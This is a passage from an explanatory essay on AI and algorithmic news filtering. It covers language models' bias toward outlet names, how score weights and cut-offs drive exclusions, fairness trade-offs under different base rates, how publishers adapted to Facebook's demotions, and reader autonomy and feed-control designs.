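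Neither study can show whether the experts themselves are right. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which examines how models that process both images and text treat eight outlets, counts a match with Media Bias/Fact Check as agreement with "one professional standard", not as the truth about any outlet. The name-swapping experiment avoids the issue because it needs only AllSides' labels for left, centre and right, not quality ratings.

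#### Whether the outlets differ

Swapping the outlets' names rules out differences between the articles as the cause of the shift, but it doesn't show whether the outlets differ in reliability. An editor who can't verify a report will also rely more on Reuters than on an unknown site, and will usually be right to. Khan and colleagues therefore take no position on whether the models' preferences are desirable. Their experiment establishes that models use the name, and a defender of a filter that does this can answer that the name is useful evidence.

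That defence is reasonable when the filter knows little else about an article, but weaker when the filter can read the article. It also depends on how much weight the filter gives the source's name. Song and colleagues measured that weight in searches for products, hotels and research papers. They compared pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and counted only cases where the model selected just one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured website and the better one from a disfavoured website, the model typically chose the worse one 68% of the time. When the websites were swapped, it did so 2% of the time.

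A news filter with preferences that strong would often choose the worse of two articles because of where they appeared. This would be much harder to prove, however, because news has no equivalent of a list of requirements.

### What prompts, article text and stated criteria change

Developers usually try to correct a model by changing its instructions or the information it gets, since most of them can't retrain it. The studies tested several such changes:

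| Change | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model not to favour any outlet | Khan and colleagues | Little change, and sometimes a stronger preference for left-leaning and centrist articles |
| Telling the model that it is a political Independent | Yang and Menczer | Four of nine models tilted left, compared with seven without the instruction |
| Asking for popular posts instead of thought-provoking ones | Pagan and colleagues (April) | Left-leaning authors' gain fell from 16.7 points to about zero |
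| Hiding web addresses and source names | Song and colleagues | The gap between favoured and disfavoured websites shrank by about 12 points |
| Adding the same price to two products that lacked one | Song and colleagues | The favoured shop was chosen less often, by 3 to 28 points |

A general appeal to fairness is the easiest of these to write and seems to be the least useful. Song and colleagues got a similar result when they told models that a shop's web address had no relation to its prices, which changed the favoured shop's share of choices by little more than a percentage point. Telling the models that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap lowered that share by 7 to 23 points. But this replaces one bias with another, and the developer has to know in advance which source the model is biased against.

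Specific goals work better if the information given to the model shows whether an item meets them. When Khan and colleagues had models choose between sellers on Amazon, GPT-4.1 nano picked the cheapest seller 48% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when the prompt prioritized price. For news, an equivalent instruction would be to prefer articles that name their sources or link to documents. That seems more promising than telling the model to be unbiased, though none of these experiments tested this on news.

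Assigning a model a political role has a large effect on how it rates news outlets. Yang and Menczer found that every model tilted right when told it was a Republican, and all but o1-mini tilted left when told it was a Democrat. Averaging the ratings from different roles brought them closer to the experts' ratings than either party role did alone, but was hardly better than using the Independent role. An app that tells its model about a reader's politics to personalise the feed could change which outlets count as credible for that reader.

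#### More text and more criteria

Supplying information helps because a model otherwise fills the gap with what it associates with the source. Song and colleagues found that when a listing gave no price, a model's stated reason for its choice might be that the shop usually had low prices. An article's full text can fill some gaps, such as whether a report quotes anyone, but it rarely proves that the article's claims are true. The benefit also depends on the model. In Loru and colleagues' test, supplying homepages improved Gemini's ratings much more than GPT-4o mini's.

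Written criteria do not guarantee better judgment. The Gemini agents that assessed Italian outlets had criteria and a homepage to work from and could read articles, but they still rejected many outlets that NewsGuard accepts. They did worse than the models in the English-language test, which were given no criteria, though the two tests also differed in language and sample.

Facts about an outlet's standing can also mislead a model. Khan and colleagues found that models often treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age in years or its founding year. GPT-4.1 mini seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but favoured those with more when it chose between articles.

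According to the science news service idw, Germani and Spitale recommend scoring texts on evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments, and running the same question with and without the source. The comparison takes little effort and would reveal the kind of effect they measured. The scoring scheme is sensible, but they present it as a tip, not a result of their experiment.

Hiding the outlet's name from the model is the most direct way to stop it from relying on a reputation it has learned. This also deprives the filter of some useful information, and it doesn't remove preferences triggered by the text itself. A company that can train its own model could also retrain it to reduce the bias. Song and colleagues retrained three models that favoured Amazon over other shops, using examples in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time. Amazon's share of choices between equally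 good products fell from 54–63% to 50–52%.

#### Newer models

The news experiments above mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, so their figures may not apply to an app that runs a model from late 2026. More capable models may not be much better at judging news, since Yang and Menczer found that larger models were not consistently more accurate or less biased than smaller ones from the same company.

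Song and colleagues' October 2026 study includes newer models, but it covers shopping, hotels and research papers instead of news. Replacing a disfavoured website's name with a favoured one made GPT-5.6-Luna 27 points more likely to choose the same product, and Gemini 3.7 Flash 38.5 points more likely. For research papers, the effect was about 14 points for both models. Within the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger preferences than the older ones.

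## How scores are combined into a decision to exclude

Even if better models improved a filter's scores, someone would still have to decide how much each score counts and what total is too low. Alex Fink admitted to Reimagining the Internet that Otherweb's overall grade was "not objectively defined" but an attempt to match people's intuition.

### Two articles and one cut-off

Suppose a filter's classifiers make no mistakes. Article A is a detailed report on a hospital's failings by a reporter who is plainly furious about them. It scores 0.9 for information and 0.3 for neutral tone. Article B covers the same hospital calmly but contains less information, and scores 0.6 for information and 0.8 for neutral tone. The filter multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and removes any article whose total is below 0.7.

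| Weight on information | Weight on tone | Article A | Article B | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.66 | Only A |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.68 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Only B |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.72 | Only B |

The rows differ only in how much anger a reader should put up with in return for information, so a more accurate tone classifier wouldn't settle which row is right. Setting the cut-off involves a similar judgment. With a cut-off of 0.65 instead of 0.7, the reader would see both articles under the first two sets of weights.

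Economists who rank countries on several measures have the same problem. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes many statistical ways to set weights and concludes that, whichever is used, "weights are essentially value judgements". Even equal weights are value judgements, because their effect depends on what the designer chose to measure. If a filter gave equal weight to informativeness, subjectivity, propaganda and hateful language, the last three, which all concern how an article is written, would make up three-quarters of its score. An article that did badly on one of those three would probably do badly on the others, so the filter would penalize it several times for much the same thing.

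Adding scores also lets a high one make up for a low one. To limit this, a designer can raise each score to the power of its weight and multiply the results, which penalizes very low scores more. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A then gets 0.65 instead of 0.72, and the filter excludes it. Or the designer can set a minimum of 0.5 for every trait, which A fails under any weights. A minimum makes sense for hateful language, since few people think good sourcing excuses it. But if a classifier mistakes a quoted slur for the reporter's own, the filter excludes the article regardless of its other scores.

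The Factual's *How It Works* describes a grading service that combined four measures: the site's record, the author's expertise, the article's sources and its tone. The Factual interpreted the resulting percentage as the probability that an article was informative, and considered anything above 75% highly likely to be so. A Washington Post article by a writer with a long record on meteorology got 73%, partly because it had only one link and four quotations. The Factual conceded that articles from Reuters and The Economist could get lower grades for lack of a named author, and that outlets that choose not to link to sources would too. Checking the probability would require someone to decide which articles are informative, and a formula that rewards bylines and links already makes part of that decision.

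### Who chooses the weights

According to *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023), employees at large platforms usually choose the weights, relying on experiments with users, surveys and their own judgment. The weights can have effects the employees did not expect. Facebook once gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like, and its internal evidence linked the heavy weight on the angry face to more misinformation and low-quality content.

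Facebook also showed how much a single weight can change the news people see. After the 2020 American election, it increased the weight of its score for "news ecosystem quality", an internal estimate of how rigorous an outlet's journalism is, apparently without changing the scores themselves. Engadget, citing the New York Times, reported that CNN and NPR became more visible, and Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less so. Facebook soon reversed the change, although some employees had asked whether it could be permanent.

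### Why a cleaner feed means more wrongful exclusions

How often an exclusion is wrong depends on the filter's accuracy and on the base rate, the share of incoming articles that are clickbait by the chosen benchmark. Tests can hide the effect of the base rate. About half the headlines in the test of the ClickGuard browser extension, for example, were clickbait, which is more than most feeds contain. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 articles if a filter correctly classified 91% of the clickbait and 91% of the other articles.

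| | 20% are clickbait | 5% are clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait articles | 200 | 50 |
| Clickbait the filter excludes (91%) | 182 | 45.5 |
| Decent articles | 800 | 950 |
| Decent articles the filter excludes (9%) | 72 | 85.5 |
| Share of exclusions that are false | 28% | 65% |

The filter is equally accurate in both columns. The second has less clickbait to catch and more decent articles to get wrong, so nearly two in three exclusions are mistakes. To bring that down to one in ten without missing more clickbait, the filter would have to be right about 99.5% of the decent articles. A company can get closer to this by lowering the cut-off, but the filter will then miss more clickbait.

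So a company that starts with a careful list of good outlets, as Otherweb did, should expect a larger share of its exclusions to be wrong. Fink said that Otherweb removed more than half of the articles from those outlets. By the same rough arithmetic, a filter with 91% accuracy on each class removes half of all articles only if half of them belong in the excluded category. Either most of what "the best of the best" published was uninformative by Otherweb's standard, or the filter removed many articles that met it.

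### When outlets have different base rates

Clickbait is much more common on some sites than on others, as the Romanian corpus showed. Such differences bring three reasonable standards of fairness into conflict: exclusions are right equally often for every group of outlets (equal precision), the filter misses the same share of each group's clickbait (equal miss rates), or decent articles run the same risk of removal in every group (equal false-exclusion rates).

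Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these quantities are tied together. With p as the base rate:

false-exclusion rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

The equation comes from measuring the same false exclusions in two ways, as a share of the decent articles and as a share of everything the filter excluded. If two groups have the same precision and miss rate, the last two factors are the same, so their false-exclusion rates must differ whenever p does, unless the filter never excludes a decent article.

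If 20% of articles in a group of tabloids are clickbait and 5% of articles in a group of broadsheets are, the factor p / (1 − p) is 0.25 for the tabloids and 0.053 for the broadsheets. Because of this nearly fivefold difference, the two groups must differ on at least one measure. Each cell below gives the tabloids' figure and then the broadsheets'.

| What the company makes equal | Precision | Clickbait missed | Decent articles excluded |
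|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rates and false-exclusion rates | 72%, 35% | 9%, 9% | 9%, 9% |
| Precision and miss rates | 72%, 72% | 9%, 9% | 9%, 1.9% |
| Precision and false-exclusion rates | 72%, 72% | 81%, 9% | 1.9%, 1.9% |

Equal error rates help good tabloid reporters, because their work is no more likely to be wrongly excluded than anyone else's, but broadsheets can complain that most of their excluded articles should have been kept. Equal precision and miss rates help a company that has to defend its decisions, because an exclusion is equally likely to be correct for both groups, but a decent tabloid article is almost five times as likely to be excluded as a decent broadsheet one. If the company instead equalises precision and false-exclusion rates, it protects decent tabloid articles by letting through four-fifths of the tabloids' clickbait, which is good for the tabloids but bad for readers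 who wanted a filter. The company may need a separate cut-off for each group to reach any of these targets, and would then have to explain why it treats identical scores differently.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both findings could be true because the two groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for the black defendants in the data and 39% for the white ones. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) has a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no ratings.

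The same argument could easily arise over politics in a news filter. NewsGuard rates right-leaning American sites lower overall. If a filter uses a benchmark with that pattern, a conservative publisher may be able to show that the filter removes more of the decent articles from conservative sites, while the company shows that its exclusions are equally accurate for both sides. More data won't settle the dispute, because Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

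The base rates come from the benchmark. If annotators were too quick to label one side's honest headlines as clickbait, that side's base rate would be too high and some false exclusions would count as correct. All three measures could then look fine even if the filter treated that side unfairly.

### A filter built on public broadcasters' values

Otherweb's formula was private, but a filter's designers can publish their value judgments, as Mel and Noir (2025) do in *Public Service Algorithm* for a system at the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Its members exchange about 2,000 stories a day through a project called A European Perspective, far more than its editors can read. A committee of mostly senior editors set four criteria for choosing among them: in-depth analysis, diversity, relevance across borders, and a forward-looking approach to problems. A language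 model reads each article, writes out its reasons, and then gives up to five points on each criterion.

Each point has a written condition. For in-depth analysis, an article gets one point each for verifiable facts, essential details, an expert voice, at least two named sources and broader insights. For diversity, it gets one point each for focusing on an ethnic or linguistic minority, focusing on a disadvantaged age group or a disability, focusing on a gender or sexual minority, including personal testimony and explaining the group's vulnerability. An excellent story about the Roma that had nothing to do with age, disability, gender or sexuality could get at most three of these five points. The scoring therefore favors stories that cover every group at once, though I doubt the editors intended this.

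To test the system, Mel and Noir picked 30 articles at random, translated them into English and invited 30 experienced editors to rate them. Only 27 editors took part, and some rated just a few articles. Eight models, including GPT-4o, Qwen 72B and several from Meta and Mistral, rated the same articles.

Individual editors' ratings differed widely. One gave an average of 0.18 points for diversity and another gave 3.2. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of the average of all the editors' ratings was 0.94 for in-depth analysis, 0.89 for cross-border relevance, 0.79 for diversity and 0.75 for the forward-looking criterion. Averaging many ratings cancels out a lot of disagreement, so a single editor's ratings would be less reliable. If ten editors contributed to each average, 0.75 would correspond to only about 0.23 for a single editor, and 0.94 to about 0.62.

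Mel and Noir then ranked the articles by average rating and compared the editors' top five with each model's. They report an overlap of 0.75 for the best two models, Qwen 72B and Mistral Nemo, which is impossible with lists of five. In their published lists, each of these models picked four of the editors' five. A random choice would do that less than once in a thousand times, so the result is impressive even with so few articles. Three other models matched three of the editors' picks. The remaining three matched two, and a random choice would match at least two about 18% of the time. Six of the eight models also picked article 28, which the editors had left out of their top five.

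The four criteria probably didn't influence the ranking equally, even though averaging the ratings seems to give them equal weight. More than half of the editors' diversity ratings were zero, while their ratings for in-depth analysis were spread across the scale. A criterion does little to separate articles if most of them get the same score on it, so in-depth analysis probably affected the ranking most.

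The plan is for editors to use the scores as a threshold when they select stories for users, but Mel and Noir don't say where the threshold would be or test one. The criteria seem better suited to promoting articles than to excluding them, since an accurate, useful report of a local election could get no points for diversity or for looking forward. Mel and Noir say that human oversight remains essential, that translation may lose nuances, and that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Still, anyone who dislikes the standard can read it, including the condition for each point, and say what is wrong with it.

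### How publishers adapt

The calculations so far treat the articles as fixed, but publishers respond to filters. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that researchers have concentrated on whether ranked feeds change readers' beliefs. It adds that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what is available to read. The paper is a commentary without new data, but there is earlier evidence for the idea. Leaked Facebook documents quoted by Milli and colleagues record that European political parties felt a change to the algorithm had forced them to be more negative.

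A quality filter also gives publishers an incentive to change how they write. Suppose Article A goes through the filter that puts a weight of 0.6 on tone. It scores 0.54, and a perfect information score would raise that only to 0.58. If an editor cuts enough angry adjectives to raise the tone score from 0.3 to 0.57, the article passes. Readers would then get the same facts in a calmer voice, which some would consider an improvement and others a loss.

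Milli and colleagues modelled two publishers competing for one reader's attention. Both put the most effort into signals that carry a lot of weight in the ranking and are easy to manipulate. Because they make the same effort, the better item is as likely to come first as if neither had tried, and the effort is wasted. The reader therefore does best when the weights favour signals that reflect what the reader values and that the system can predict reliably. Publishers also benefit when those signals are hard to manipulate. This result assumes that manipulation is equally hard for both publishers. A national newspaper with a team that optimises headlines can probably adapt faster than a local site with two reporters, and then the filter would favour the newspaper for reasons unrelated to quality.

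Keeping ranking weights secret makes manipulation harder, but it also prevents outsiders from examining the value judgments in them. X published its weights in 2023, when a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, but omitted them "for security reasons" from the code it released in early 2026, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Users still posted theories about how to reach more people, though John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that nobody could draw such conclusions from the release.

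#### After Facebook's demotions

Upworthy, known for headlines that made readers curious, is the usual example of a publisher that Facebook brought down. According to NPR's *Upworthy Was One of the Hottest Sites Ever* (2017), its monthly visitors fell from a high of 87 million to 68 million in December 2013, 49 million a month later and about 20 million by November 2014. NPR blames changes to Facebook's feed that began around November 2013. The steepest fall came before August 2014, when Facebook announced its first rule explicitly against click-baiting.

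Digiday's *Facebook withdrawal* was more doubtful at the time. Some of Upworthy's imitators were still growing, and Facebook's share of the traffic to sites like Upworthy had stayed about the same, so readers may have tired of the style. Upworthy adapted by hiring Amy O'Leary, formerly of the New York Times, to lead a move into original longform stories, but Digiday reported that Upworthy's traffic was essentially flat.

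Facebook's 2016 rule gave publishers a clearer incentive, because a Page that stopped posting clickbait headlines would stop being demoted. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, said that a publisher with 48 clickbait posts out of 50 a day would lose significant reach, according to The Verge Today's *Facebook clickbait news feed changes*. He gave no figure for a publisher with five, which might reasonably have guessed that it would not be demoted.

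The best direct evidence of adaptation concerns political content rather than clickbait. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, matched the print and online headlines of articles in major American newspapers and measured their slant by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans favour in Congress. On 19 July 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its algorithm to show less political content. Over the next three weeks, average views of news posts fell by about 27%. For each point of slant in a print headline, the gap between the print and online versions shrank from about 0.71 points to 0.41. The emotional tone of the headlines, the number of posts and the rate at which people who saw a post responded to it didn't change, so a sudden shift in readers' tastes is unlikely to explain the smaller gap.

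The newspapers did not necessarily become more neutral, though. Their online headlines followed the print ones more closely, even when the print ones were slanted. Shen's explanation is that rewriting a print headline for Facebook was no longer worth the effort. The measure of slant is also crude. It gave the New York Times online headline "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act" a strongly left-leaning score of −7.17, but gave the print version, which had "Dismantling the Care Act", a zero. Shen estimates from a model of the market that changes to the algorithm could remove about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online, but this estimate depends much more on modelling assumptions than the three-week comparison does.

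Over a longer period, demotion seems to have suppressed low-quality news without getting rid of it. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) covers more than 5 million posts from 40 news organisations. Reactions to their posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, and especially sharply for low-quality sources, while reactions to non-news pages rose. A fall in the supply of news doesn't explain the drop. When Facebook reversed its policy in 2025, reactions rose again, particularly for low-quality sources. Reactions only indirectly measure what people saw, but the rebound suggests that many of these publishers had waited for the rule to change instead of improving their work.

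If publishers adapt by cutting clickbait from 20% of their output to 5%, the share of excluded articles that aren't clickbait rises from 28% to 65%, even if the filter is as accurate as before. The filter may well become less accurate, because publishers will drop the wording it catches most easily and keep the wording it misses. A company that tested its filter only at launch would miss both changes.

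## What readers choose and what is chosen for them

When a filter starts to exclude a publisher's articles, the publisher can see its traffic fall. Readers usually notice nothing, because an article that never appears leaves no gap in the feed. The autonomy objection is that this wrongs readers, even when the excluded article was poor. It has three premises:

1. Readers are entitled to choose what they read.
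2. A company that excludes articles without telling readers takes away a choice they don't know they had.
3. The benefit to readers isn't large enough to justify this.

A more accurate classifier wouldn't answer the objection, because it would still make the choice for the reader.

### Whether readers lose a choice

One reply is that every editor selects. A newspaper prints a small share of the agency reports it receives, and few people think it wrongs its readers by leaving out the rest. Readers therefore aren't entitled to be shown every article. At most, they are entitled not to be stopped from finding an article they want. Otherweb doesn't stop them, since a Guardian article that it excludes is still on The Guardian's website.

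Readers know that a newspaper is its editor's selection, while an aggregator shows them other publishers' work. Someone who follows The Guardian through an app and doesn't see a story there may assume that The Guardian didn't cover it. If the app filtered the story out, it has given that reader a false belief about the newspaper. The risk is greatest for people who get nearly all their news in one place.

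Another reply is that readers use a filter because they want someone else to choose. Fink described Otherweb to Reimagining the Internet as a "walled garden" where people would never encounter junk, and he expected no more than 10% to 20% of the population to want it. People who install such an app have made a choice, and asking them to approve every exclusion would defeat its purpose. Companies whose feeds offer no quality filter also make a choice for their readers. Fink's complaint about Google News is also about autonomy, since he could find no way to tell it to stop showing him elephants.

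However, consent covers only what people understood when they gave it. A reader who agrees to do without "junk" is probably thinking of the elephant, not of a furious reporter's detailed account of a hospital's failings, which a filter might exclude for its tone. The consent also means less if the company later changes the weights. And people who joined Facebook to see their friends' photographs did not ask it to demote clickbait.

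#### Paternalism about knowledge

Philosophers use the term epistemic paternalism for controlling what information people get to improve their knowledge. Alvin Goldman introduced it in a 1991 article, *Epistemic Paternalism*. One of his main examples was the American rules of evidence, under which judges keep some facts, such as a defendant's past crimes, from jurors because they may give them too much weight. Goldman argued that such control is sometimes justified, depending on whether it makes people's beliefs more accurate.

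Jurors often don't know what evidence the judge has excluded, so secrecy alone doesn't make an exclusion wrong. But the lawyers on both sides do know, and they can argue about it before the judge decides. With most news filters, nobody outside the company can both see what is being excluded and argue about it beforehand.

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij gives a more precise definition in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013). A practice is paternalistic if it interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, does so without consulting them, and aims to leave them better informed. By this definition, Otherweb is hardly paternalistic towards people who installed it for its filter, since they agreed to filtering in general. Facebook's rules against clickbait come closer, because the company surveyed some users about headlines but didn't ask each user whether to demote clickbait in their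 feed.

Ahlstrom-Vij thinks that people sometimes need such interference because they are too confident in their own judgment to adopt measures that would help them. He defends it only if the evidence makes it highly likely that the people affected will be better off, and if other reasons, such as moral ones, don't count against it. Many news filters would be hard to justify by this test. When little of the incoming news is clickbait, even a fairly accurate filter can be wrong about most of the items it excludes.

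These mistakes matter more when only one outlet has covered a story. Fink found that many outlets write about the same events, so a reader who misses one report on a central bank's decision loses little. But a reader who misses the only report on a town council's contracts can't get that news from another outlet.

### What readers want to want

Defenders of filters often say that clicks are a poor guide to what people want. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) can help explain this view. It distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting to watch an elephant play with bubbles, from second-order desires, which are about which desires to have. Frankfurt's example is an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but wants not to be moved by that desire. A reader who clicks on the elephant story and wishes they were less easily distracted has a much milder form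 of the same conflict. Removing the story takes away an option but helps this reader act as they would like to.

Some readers regret clicking on a light story, such as one about an elephant. Others enjoy it, and a filter that removes it frustrates them. A company can't use clicks to tell the two groups apart. Asking readers works better, but people may say they want serious news only because they think they should.

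#### Asking Twitter users about their feeds

People's stated preferences are what they say they want, and their revealed preferences are what their behaviour suggests they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting engagement such as replies and retweets. The researchers mixed the two sets and asked the user, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

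Overall, users liked the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger. So engagement was a poor guide to what users liked mainly for politics, and for tweets in general it did no worse than chronological order.

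Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed from the ten tweets that each user most wanted. It contained less anger and partisan hostility than the algorithm's feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. The share of political tweets that attacked the other side was about the same in both feeds. A filter that follows people's considered wishes could therefore show them less of what their political opponents think.

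Making a feed less hostile doesn't inevitably increase users' exposure to their own side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and an algorithm that favoured hostile tweets had picked half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between tweets that users wanted equally, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more from their own side.

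#### Choosing for somebody else

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them more. The researchers defined quality largely by NewsGuard's scores, so the study doesn't show how participants themselves would have rated the sources.

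The final sample was 20 people, all chosen because what they said differed from what they did. The researchers counted 34 of the 38 eligible people as showing this gap, but the test was easy to meet. A person only had to engage with low-quality news and then give it one coin or none. An even split would have given each post 1.25 coins, so giving a post one coin was hardly a rejection.

In interviews, the participants then built a news feed from 15 posts for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds resembled a ranking by engagement even less than random feeds did. The participants' feeds mixed political sides about as much as the engagement ranking did, whereas the tweets that the Twitter users preferred came more from their own side.

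One possible explanation is that the Twitter users were choosing for themselves, and people may be more high-minded about what others should read. If so, a company that asks its users to design a good feed for everyone could get a stricter filter than most of them would want for themselves.

### Whether clickbait does harm

The case for overriding a reader's choice is stronger if clickbait does harm. In *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning*, Munger, Luca and colleagues (2020) expected clickbait headlines to worsen polarisation, lower trust in the media and help readers remember more of the article, but found none of these effects. They recruited one group on Mechanical Turk and another through an eye-catching Facebook advertisement, reasoning that people who click on such advertisements are the ones clickbait attracts. The 2019 preprint reports complete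 data from 1,608 people in the first group and 1,303 in the second.

The researchers randomly assigned each person a headline to click. Four of the five headlines led to the same article about a monthly jobs report, and the fifth led to a sports story. One plain headline was "Trump economic policies working". Its clickbait version was "Democrats won't like this economic news: Trump policies working!" In the other pair, the policies were not working. Afterwards, participants rated how warmly they felt towards each party and how much they trusted the media, and answered three factual questions about the jobs report.

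Clickbait made no statistically significant difference to any of these outcomes. Participants apparently read the article, since those who got the sports story answered fewer questions correctly in nearly every group. They didn't particularly like clickbait either. Most of them had earlier picked headlines from a list, and clickbait versions made up 47% of their political choices on average.

This is good evidence that one such headline has little effect, but it doesn't show that clickbait in general is harmless. Participants saw a single headline once, so the experiment couldn't detect effects that build up over years. Everyone who got the jobs report read the same text, so nobody clicked through to an empty or misleading article. The headlines also stated their main point, so a filter that looks for withheld information would not have flagged them. When participants had to open the article,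 31% of the Facebook group dropped out, compared with 6% of the Mechanical Turk group, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed.

Later research found harm from a more deceptive kind of headline. In *Misleading Polls in the Media*, Graham, Hillygus and Trexler (2024) tested stories that misrepresent opinion polls to make the American public look incompetent. In two experiments with national samples, people who saw such stories thought the public less fit for democratic citizenship. The harm probably comes more from the false claim than from the tempting style. If so, removing misleading headlines is easier to justify than removing trivial or teasing ones.

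Headline style may also matter less to readers than the article does. In an experiment for *Here's What to Know About Clickbait* (2020), editing the text affected how people rated its quality and credibility more than the headline's style did.

#### Wasted time and news avoidance

None of these experiments tested Fink's most frequent complaint, that clickbait wastes time. The complaint is plausible, especially when a headline withholds a fact that would have fitted into it. Readers then have to open the article to learn, for instance, which brand is more powerful than Google. But an app can save them that time by rewriting the headline, so the wasted time is a weak reason to exclude the article.

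Fink also hopes to win back people who have given up on news, and told Reimagining the Internet that 42% of American adults try to avoid it. The Reuters Institute reported the same figure in 2022 for Americans who sometimes or often avoid the news. Across the many countries in its survey, people most often said they avoided news because it covered politics and the pandemic too much or because it hurt their mood. Sober reporting of grim events can cause both problems, so removing clickbait might bring few of these people back.

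Some evidence suggests that clickbait drives away regular readers. The 2019 preprint cites a remark by Washington Post editors, who found that headlines chosen to get the most clicks reduced overall traffic because they put off the readers most likely to open a second or third article. This is a second-hand account of internal tests, but it gives publishers a commercial reason to write better headlines.

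In both groups that Munger and colleagues studied, older people and non-Democrats chose clickbait more often, so a filter against it would remove more of what they would have picked. These differences were small compared with people's preference for news that favoured their own party.

### Ways to give readers control

A company can avoid much of the autonomy objection by letting readers decide more for themselves, but each of the usual methods still lets someone else set part of the standard.

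| Form of control | What the reader decides | What someone else decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sliders and outlet switches | How strict the filter is and which outlets it uses | What the scores measure |
| Labels without exclusion | Whether to read each article | What the label measures |
| A choice of outside filters | Whose filter to use | How that filter works |
| A feed built from a written description | What the feed should contain | How a model interprets the description |

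#### Sliders and switches

Otherweb lets readers turn off outlets. On its App Store page, Valurank says readers can also swipe left to see less of a topic and "manually adjust every single thing we did". Outlet switches are easy to understand because readers know what they are turning off. A threshold for subjectivity is harder to set because its effect depends on what the annotators considered subjective. Readers would also need to see which articles a stricter setting removes, and the page mentions no list of them.

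Many people steer their feeds without using the settings. The interviewees in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) lingered on posts, refreshed the feed or followed accounts to show a platform what they wanted. Twelve had stopped using a platform or switched to another when the recommendations became repetitive or no longer matched their interests. A company can learn from such signals that a reader is bored, but not whether the filter removed something the reader would have wanted.

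#### Labels

Labels answer the autonomy objection best because they leave every article in place, but readers may not act on them. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* reports a 2020 field experiment in which randomly chosen Americans were encouraged to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which puts reliability ratings beside links in search results and social feeds. It drew on surveys of 3,337 people and browsing data from 968.

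After three weeks, the labels had produced no detectable average change in how much news people read from low-quality sites, and they hadn't noticeably reduced belief in popular false claims. The people who had read the most misinformation showed signs of improvement, but this evidence was only suggestive. Most people read few unreliable sites to begin with, so the labels had little to change. A company that replaced exclusion with labels would respect its readers' choices more, but it shouldn't expect most of them to read differently.

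#### Filters from outside companies

In 2020, a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed that independent companies filter what people see on large platforms. The group called the filtering software middleware because it would sit between the platform and the user. The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 similarly asked European lawmakers, in *EU regulation of recommender systems in the Digital Services Act*, to separate the hosting of content from its selection. Readers could then choose a different standard without leaving the platform where their friends and favourite publishers are.

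The social network Bluesky already works somewhat like this. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed of academic papers that researchers run there. When a user opens the feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the researchers' software, which returns a ranked list of posts. Bluesky places no constraints on that list, so an outside news filter could apply a strict, loose or partisan standard.

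One drawback of this arrangement is that the operator of every outside filter learns who opened it and when. Readers also have to compare filters whose inner workings they may not understand, and some will choose one that removes the other political side. The filters need funding too. Graze, a company that helps people build Bluesky feeds without writing code, lets them put advertisements in the feeds, according to *Bluesky Report*. Since Fink blames clickbait on advertising, the operators of a quality filter funded by advertisements could face the same temptation as the publishers they judge.

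#### Feeds from a written description

Readers can now also describe a feed in their own words, for example with Bluesky's Attie, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude. Attie was still invitation-only in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky's new Attie app uses AI to give you full control*. One sample request in Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant* is for electronic music from people in the user's network.

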